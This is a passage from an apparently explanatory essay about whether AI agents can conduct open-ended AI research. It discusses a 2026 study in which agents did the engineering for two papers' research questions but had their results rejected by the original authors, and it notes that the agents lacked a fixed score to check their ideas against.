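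Choosing and judging research may be part of that remaining work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, these agents had a harder task than those in the architecture searches, which could use a fixed score to tell immediately whether an idea had worked. To redesign its own architecture without people, a system would also have to choose that score and recognise when it no longer measured anything useful.
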